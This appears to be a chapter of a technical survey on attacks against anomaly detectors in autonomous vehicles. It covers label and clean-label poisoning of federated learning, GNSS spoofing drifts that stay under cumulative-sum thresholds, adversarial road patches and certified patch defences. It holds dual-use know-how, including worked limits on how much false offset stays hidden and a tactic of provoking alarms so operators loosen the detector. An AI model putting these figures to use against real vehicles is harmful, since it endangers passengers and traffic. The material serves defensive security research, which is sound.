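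Demir, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*, measured the damage from reversed training labels in a simulated network of 100 vehicles, 94 of which had data. The vehicles trained a classifier to recognise malicious radio messages and exchanged models with their neighbours. Sharing raised average accuracy from 68.1 to 80.0 percent. When the attacker reversed all the labels in 25 vehicles, accuracy fell to 73.8 percent. With 47 vehicles attacked, it was 66.2 percent, worse than if every vehicle had trained alone on clean data. With 70, it was 53.1 percent, close to guessing.

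These figures probably overstate the damage from poisoning a given number of vehicles, because Demir and colleagues poisoned the vehicles with the best models first, and a real attacker may not know which those are. The classifier also needs labels, which a one-class detector doesn't have, so an attacker targeting a one-class detector would have to corrupt the normal data or the update itself.

*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that alters some of the normal training messages so that they resemble malicious ones but keeps their "normal" label. As the number of compromised vehicles grew, the classifier accepted more of the attacker's messages, but its accuracy on unaltered data barely changed and so gave little warning of the attack. The paper's defence kept the attack's success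 low, but it compares suspicious samples with known malicious ones, so a detector trained only on normal data could not use it without changes.

The server can instead filter the updates. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, which in the example above leaves the correct value of 1. *Scalable Hierarchical AI-Blockchain Framework for Real-Time Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a system that uses this method and is meant to tolerate up to 30 percent malicious vehicles, but was tested with 20 percent. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) proposes excluding updates that differ strongly from the majority, and acknowledges that this fails if too many vehicles are compromised.

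Such filters can also discard useful updates. If one car drives through the first snow of the year, its legitimate update may differ from all the others, and the server may reject it as malicious. An unusual update, like an unusual input to the detector in the car, can come from either a new driving condition or an attack.

Liu and Papadimitratos let other participants test each update on their own data before the server accepts it. They intended this to remove poor-quality data and assumed that every participant was honest. Such a test could admit the snow update if some testers had also driven in snow. But if the testers had only clean data, it would not stop an attack like the one Sagduyu and colleagues designed, because the harmful model performs normally on such data.

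## Attackers who know the detector

An adaptive attacker uses knowledge of the detector, which may be incomplete, to design an attack that evades it. Someone who has read a published paper on the detector knows its method, for instance that it looks for jolts in the car's motion. Someone who owns the same model of car may be able to extract the trained network and its threshold. Anyone driving behind the car can watch for alarms, because the car may brake in response.

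An attacker's physical control matters as much as their knowledge of the detector. A spoofer controls the satellite signal but not the wheel sensors. Aldeen and colleagues point out that a successful spoofing attack also often requires knowing the car's location, route and destination. Someone who lays a patch on the road can't adjust its pattern as the car approaches.

High recall on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a detector will catch an attacker who knows how it works, because those attacks were not designed to evade it. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, showed this on a room-sized water-treatment plant. Their detector predicted the water's acidity with a simple linear model and kept a running total of the prediction errors. It caught every attack in their first trials. They then assumed an attacker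 who knew the model, the detection rule and the threshold, and who always kept the total below the threshold. Even when the detector used a larger linear model, this attacker could still make the water acidic enough to damage the plant within about four minutes.

Lowering the threshold does not restore recall, because the attacker responds with a gentler attack. Recall against this attacker is zero at every threshold, so it can't show which detector is better. A more useful measure is how much damage the attacker can do without causing an alarm.

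### How far a false position can drift without an alarm

For satellite positions, that damage depends on the tolerance that the cumulative-sum rule subtracts from its running total at each step. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 metres, there are ten steps a second, and the sensors have no random error. If a false position drifts 0.05 metres to the left at each step, the rule adds 0.05 and subtracts 0.05, so the total stays at zero and the drift can continue indefinitely at 0.5 metres a second. A car that fully follows the false position reaches the edge of a highway lane, 0.735 metres away, in about 1.5 seconds.

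The attacker can also use up the threshold. The running total is always at least as large as the accumulated offset minus the tolerance for every step so far. As long as the total stays below the threshold,

hidden offset ≤ threshold + number of steps × tolerance

With a threshold of 1 metre, up to 3 metres of false offset can stay hidden after four seconds.

Random errors make the attack less certain but don't prevent it. Suppose the residual has a standard deviation of 0.10 metres per step, as in the earlier examples. During a drift of 0.5 metres a second, the total fluctuates and reaches the alarm threshold of 1 metre after about 12 seconds on average, when the position is about 6 metres off. If the drift is half as fast, the alarm takes about three and a half minutes on average, but the car reaches the lane edge in three seconds.

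A designer who lowers the tolerance must raise the threshold to keep false alarms equally rare. The table pairs each tolerance with the threshold that gives about one false alarm every four hours, assuming independent errors that follow a bell curve. The hidden offsets are the maximums given by the formula, which ignores random errors.

| Tolerance per step | Threshold | Drift that never accumulates | Hidden offset after 2 seconds | Hidden offset after 10 seconds |
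|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 0.51 m | 1.0 m/s | 2.5 m | 10.5 m |
| 0.05 m | 1.00 m | 0.5 m/s | 2.0 m | 6.0 m |
| 0.025 m | 1.84 m | 0.25 m/s | 2.3 m | 4.3 m |
| 0.01 m | 3.86 m | 0.1 m/s | 4.1 m | 4.9 m |

A low tolerance limits the offset an attacker can hide during a long attack but allows a larger one during a short attack. Under all of these settings, even a two-second attack can hide an offset of at least 0.735 metres. An additional limit on the size of single steps would stop the largest jumps, but not the drift.

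More accurate sensors help because every distance in the table shrinks in proportion to the random error. With a tenth of the error, a tolerance of 0.005 metres and a threshold of 0.10 metres, an attacker could hide an offset of only 0.6 metres after ten seconds. But at 15 metres a second, a steady heading error of 0.2 degrees would use up that tolerance in normal driving.

These limits apply to the satellite position, not to the car, which moves much less when sensor fusion is working well. They matter most when fusion gives the false position a large weight.

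Replacing the rule with a neural network does not necessarily remove the hidden region. The September 2026 detector by Sabir and colleagues also subtracts a tolerance before it accumulates evidence, so a slow enough drift adds little or nothing to its total. The network also receives the current residual and might learn to recognise weaker signs of an attack, so the formula doesn't give the exact limit of what it can detect.

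### Limiting the offset instead of the speed

The lane check by Shen and colleagues compares positions rather than movements, so its tolerance limits the total offset. They calculated that if the lane detector makes no error, an attacker with full knowledge of the check can shift the fused position by at most 0.7 metres in a single reading without an alarm. To hold the offset, the attacker has to keep it at the tolerance of 0.6 metres, because any excess adds to the check's running total at every step.

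Errors in the lane detector let the attacker hide a larger offset. If the attacker strikes when the lane detector has an average error in the direction that helps the attack, the hidden offset rises to between 0.82 and 0.99 metres, depending on the recording. With a rare, very large error, it reaches 1.06 to 1.29 metres. An attacker needs 1.3 metres to take a car off a local road, so Shen and colleagues conclude that the check still works.

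The margin in the worst case is one centimetre, but the attacker would need to know where the lane detector errs and control the fused position instantly and precisely. The choice of goal matters more, because the check can keep a car on the road and still let it leave its lane. A shift of 0.7 metres brings a car about to the lane boundary, and well past it on a narrow local road.

### Comparing detectors by the damage they allow

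Urbina and colleagues turned this kind of calculation into a general measure. For each threshold, they find the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attack can cause, and plot it against the average time between false alarms. A detector is better than another if it allows less deviation at the same false-alarm rate.

They applied the measure to a tank in the same plant, where an attacker falsifies the water level to make the tank overflow. A test that judged each reading separately could prevent a spill only if its threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. A test that used a cumulative sum could prevent the spill with one false alarm about every 170 minutes. Both tests used the same physical model, so the improvement came from keeping a running total.

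A better model of the process also helped. In the acidity test, the attacker needed less than three minutes to reach the damaging level against the linear model and more than five against the most detailed non-linear one. The attacker could eventually reach that level against every model. These times don't transfer to cars, which can leave a lane in seconds, but detectors for cars can also be compared by how long an attacker needs to cause damage.

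Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, applied the approach to drones and a small model car. Their detector predicts a vehicle's motion from its controls. For the car, it uses the steering angle, speed and acceleration in a non-linear model, then accumulates the prediction errors. They explain that some hidden attack is always possible because an attacker can imitate whatever the model can't predict, and a vehicle whose motion could be predicted perfectly wouldn't need sensors.

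Quinonez and colleagues report that an attacker could crash a drone without being detected by earlier methods based on linear models, and that their own method was more resilient. This benefit may not carry over to full-size cars. The motion-model detector adapted from this method did little better than chance in Shen and colleagues' road tests, and a car has much less room for error than a drone in open air.

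T-GP, the detector in *ADS-Lead*, has no explicit tolerance, but the same problem applies. It looks for a jolt in the car's motion, so an attacker who knows only the method has reason to try a gentle attack. A car that moves 0.735 metres sideways over five seconds, accelerating evenly and then slowing evenly, needs a sideways acceleration of only 0.12 metres per second squared. An ordinary 3.5-metre lane change in the same time needs 0.56. A detector that accepts the lane change would probably accept the gentler movement too. The attacker's main difficulty would be getting such a smooth movement out of the fusion software, whose response is hard to predict from outside.

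### Why image detectors fail against tailored attacks

Adversarial images have no simple equivalent of a tolerance in metres, so researchers test detectors of these images by trying to defeat them. Carlini and Wagner (2017) got past a range of published detectors with attacks tailored to each one. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) found the same problem in a later group of defences, even though the designers had already tested them against tailored attacks. A detector may therefore pass its designers' test only because the test was too weak.

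Tramèr later argued that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification. Suppose a classifier and a detector work as a pair. They accept every normal image and label it correctly, and they never accept a wrong label for an image within a distance d of a normal one. A designer could turn this pair into a classifier that needs no alarm:

1. Take an input that lies within d/2 of some normal image.
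2. Search all the images within d/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts. The search must succeed, because the normal image is among them.
3. Use the label of the accepted image. That image lies within d of the normal one, so its label must be correct.

The search would take far too long to run, so the argument doesn't prove that efficient robust detectors are impossible. But a claim to have one implies that a classifier could resist changes half as large as those the detector handles. Researchers have found such classifiers very hard to build, so the claim about detection deserves the same scepticism. Lane detectors produce curves instead of labels, but the same reasoning applies if "correct" means close enough to the true lane.

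### Patch detectors in 2025

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences against 94 types of patch, using software that finds people in photographs. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the software finds people. Without a defence, patches that hide people from the software reduced the average score to 30.7. The two best defences, NutNet and PAD, raised it to 76.5 and 76.1.

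The defences ranked differently when Zheng and colleagues designed attacks with full knowledge of each one. PAD remained largely effective, but NutNet was more vulnerable, and another defence, SAC, was easy to bypass. PAD relies on a large image-segmentation model, and they attribute its resistance to how hard it is to optimise an attack through that model. They give a similar explanation for DIFFender, a defence with random steps.

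That protection is fragile, because a more efficient search might still find a successful attack. PAD also took about 30 seconds per image, during which a camera recording 20 images a second would deliver 600 more. T-GP has neither of the features that made attacks harder to optimise. Its transformer has only one layer, it adds no deliberate randomness when scoring an input, and its training encourages a steady gradient.

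Monitoring something a patch needs in order to work gives sounder protection. Zheng and colleagues found that suppressing the strong activations that Z-Mask detects, or the high entropy that Jedi detects, also weakened the patches.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues measured this trade-off for their own detector, SpaNN. They designed patches to both mislead an object detector and evade SpaNN, and tried seven different weights on evasion. When the patches began to evade SpaNN, their effect on the object detector fell faster than SpaNN's recall, so the attacker gained little.

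The same patches greatly reduced Jedi's recall, although Byrd Victorica and colleagues had not designed them against it. This result seems to contradict the comparison by Zheng and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Byrd Victorica and colleagues used a version of Jedi that raises an alarm only if covering the suspicious region changes the object detector's output. This version misses patches that have become too weak to change that output, but those patches do no harm.

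Patches that resemble ordinary pictures are a particular concern for detectors trained on normal data. Against one set of such patches, the six defences with results in Zheng and colleagues' paper changed average precision by between −6 and +10 points. The attack was also weak, since average precision was still 73 without any defence. Making the patches look natural involved a trade-off for the attacker, as evading SpaNN did. The trade-off isn't always severe, though. The faint stains of the dirty road patch steered the car in nearly every simulated attempt.

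### ADS-Lead's argument for robustness

Han and colleagues argue that ADS-Lead would resist an attacker who knows how it works. Their argument depends on three premises about how its vehicles share and update the detector. They ran no experiment with an adaptive attacker, so only their reasoning supports each premise.

Averaging across vehicles can dilute a harmful training update, but it does not protect the finished detector from attack. Han and colleagues expect averaging to mitigate an attack on a single vehicle. However, every vehicle receives the same model, so a pattern that passes the detector in one car will probably pass it in the others. Sharing the model therefore makes an attacker's analysis more valuable, because it applies to the whole fleet.

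ADS-Lead's updates may not make an attacker's knowledge obsolete, because they preserve most of the detector instead of changing it unpredictably. The encoder stays frozen and the old heads remain in use, so an input that an old head accepts may still pass after the update, depending on how the software chooses between heads. Han and colleagues didn't test updates to the satellite-spoofing model, and if nobody updates it, the attacker's knowledge of it stays current.

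Attacks can also work on models that the attacker has never examined. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *PhysPatch*, designed patches using freely available image models, then tested the patches on other vision-language models, including commercial ones. The patches were meant to make a model describe something that was not in the driving scene, such as a stop sign. For six of the tested models, the patches succeeded in 14.5 to 40.3 percent of images. These models differ much more from each other than two successive versions of T-GP would. The study shows that outdated or indirect knowledge can still be useful to an attacker, although it doesn't measure evasion of a one-class detector.

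Han and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could strike between two updates. They propose updating so often that nobody has time to extract the model and prepare an attack, but they don't say how often that would be. In the FusionRipper study, Shen and colleagues needed at most half a day to find effective settings for their attack on sensor fusion. Attacking T-GP might take more or less time, but this result suggests that weekly or even daily updates would be too slow.

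Faster updates give the server less time to check new data for missed attacks and reduce the number of vehicles that contribute to each round. An attacker who controls one participating vehicle also receives each new model when the server releases it and can start analyzing it immediately.

Updates can still make some attacks harder. A printed road patch takes time to produce and install, and its pattern can't change afterwards, so it might stop working if an update substantially altered the detector. To show this, Han and colleagues would have to design attacks against one version of ADS-Lead and measure how many still evade the next version.

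### What physical limits and independent sensors add

Some of the best protection comes from conditions the attacker can't control. Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches at several distances, angles and light levels. Without a defence, average precision rose from about 60 at close range to 85 at nine metres, so the patches lost much of their effect. A road patch is subject to similar limits, but it can be much larger, and it doesn't have to work from far away if it can steer the car at close range.

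Independent sensors limit the attacker more, because the false reading has to stay consistent with a true one. *Shared Reality* (Quinonez, Safaoui and colleagues, 2021) proposes checking whether a vehicle's sensors are measuring the same physical reality, to detect attacks that don't show in any single sensor's data. A simple check of this kind uses the residual between GNSS and the wheel sensors.

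This defence fails if the attacker can corrupt every source in the comparison. Researchers have disturbed motion sensors with sound and used lasers to disturb lidar and cameras. The *SAVIOR* detector therefore requires at least one combination of sensors and controls that can still reveal the attack. *SAVIOR* also notes that attackers are gaining range and precision, so a sensor that is safe today may not stay safe.

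*SecureNN Design of Secured Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems*, a research-project poster, describes a specially shaped object that can deceive the camera and lidar together. The attack concerns obstacles rather than lanes, but it shows that two sensors are not fully independent if the same physical change affects both.

An attacker could evade the lane check by combining a false satellite position with a misleading road pattern. If both shift the apparent lane position by the same amount, the difference stays at zero. Shen and colleagues exclude this case because, they argue, an attacker can't predict when sensor fusion will become vulnerable and so wouldn't know where on the road to place the pattern. The argument is good for FusionRipper, which depends on chance, but would be weaker for a spoofing attack whose timing the attacker could control. Shen and colleagues leave this question to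 future research.

### Certified patch detection

A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee that holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. ViP, which Byrd Victorica and colleagues describe, gives such a guarantee for image classification against adversarial patches. It makes many copies of an image, each with a different part covered, and classifies them all. The covered areas are large enough that at least one must hide the whole patch, provided the patch is of the assumed size. If the classifier labels that copy correctly, either all the copies receive the correct label, or two of them disagree and the software raises an alarm.

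The guarantee depends on the assumed size and number of patches, and on how well the classifier can label a partly covered image. It does not apply to larger patches. Harmless images can also cause disagreement, for example when a covering hides the only distinctive part of an object.

ObjectSeeker applies a similar idea to object detection. In its standard form, it divides the image along 30 horizontal and 30 vertical lines and covers each side of each line in turn. That makes 120 partly covered copies, so a camera recording 20 images a second would require 2,400 extra runs of the network every second. Zheng and colleagues note that the computation grows exponentially with the number of patches. In their test with one patch, ObjectSeeker reached an average precision of 69 with one object detector, compared with 87 for NutNet, which offers no guarantee.

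This approach is poorly suited to the dirty road patch. The patch is so large that covering it also hides most of the lane ahead, which would leave the lane detector little to find the correct lane from. Two lane estimates also rarely agree exactly, so the designer would have to allow a tolerance, and an attacker could hide a deviation within it.

### Alarms that the attacker provokes

An attacker who only wants to stop a car can trigger the detector instead of evading it. A crude jump in the satellite position may be enough to raise the alarm, and the safety response then stops the car. The false-positive rate doesn't measure this risk, because it counts only alarms on normal data.

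Shen and colleagues tested their lane check against the dirty road patch. Before an alarm, their software steers only by the fused position, so a pattern that misleads the lane detector can't steer the car. It can only create a mismatch, which triggers the alarm and makes the car brake. During braking, the software gives the false lane position less weight because it shows the larger deviation. When Shen and colleagues applied the average lane error from 40 recorded patch attacks, the car moved at most 0.08 metres from the lane centre on average and never touched the lane lines.

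The result is encouraging, but an average error is a weak test, and nobody had designed those patches to exploit the braking phase. The result also doesn't account for the effects of stopping. A car stopped in a highway lane endangers its passengers and the traffic behind it, and one patch could stop every passing car whose lane detector it misleads.

Repeated alarms may also lead people to weaken the detector. If an operator doubles the tolerance from 0.025 to 0.05 metres per step to reduce interruptions, the fastest drift that never builds up toward an alarm also doubles, from 0.25 to 0.5 metres a second. An attacker could provoke alarms for weeks to bring about that change, then attempt a hidden drift. The operator should therefore investigate a sudden rise in alarms at one place before recalibrating.

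An attacker gains less from provoking an alarm if the car doesn't stop in response. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, the software responds to a spoofing alarm by switching to a position based on the camera and a map, so that the car can keep driving. They tested this in a simulator and on recorded drives. But the switch makes the car depend more on its lane detector, so an attacker who can also place a pattern on the road might provoke the alarm to cause the switch. Slowing down after the switch and continuing to check the camera against lidar would reduce this danger without stopping the car at every alarm.
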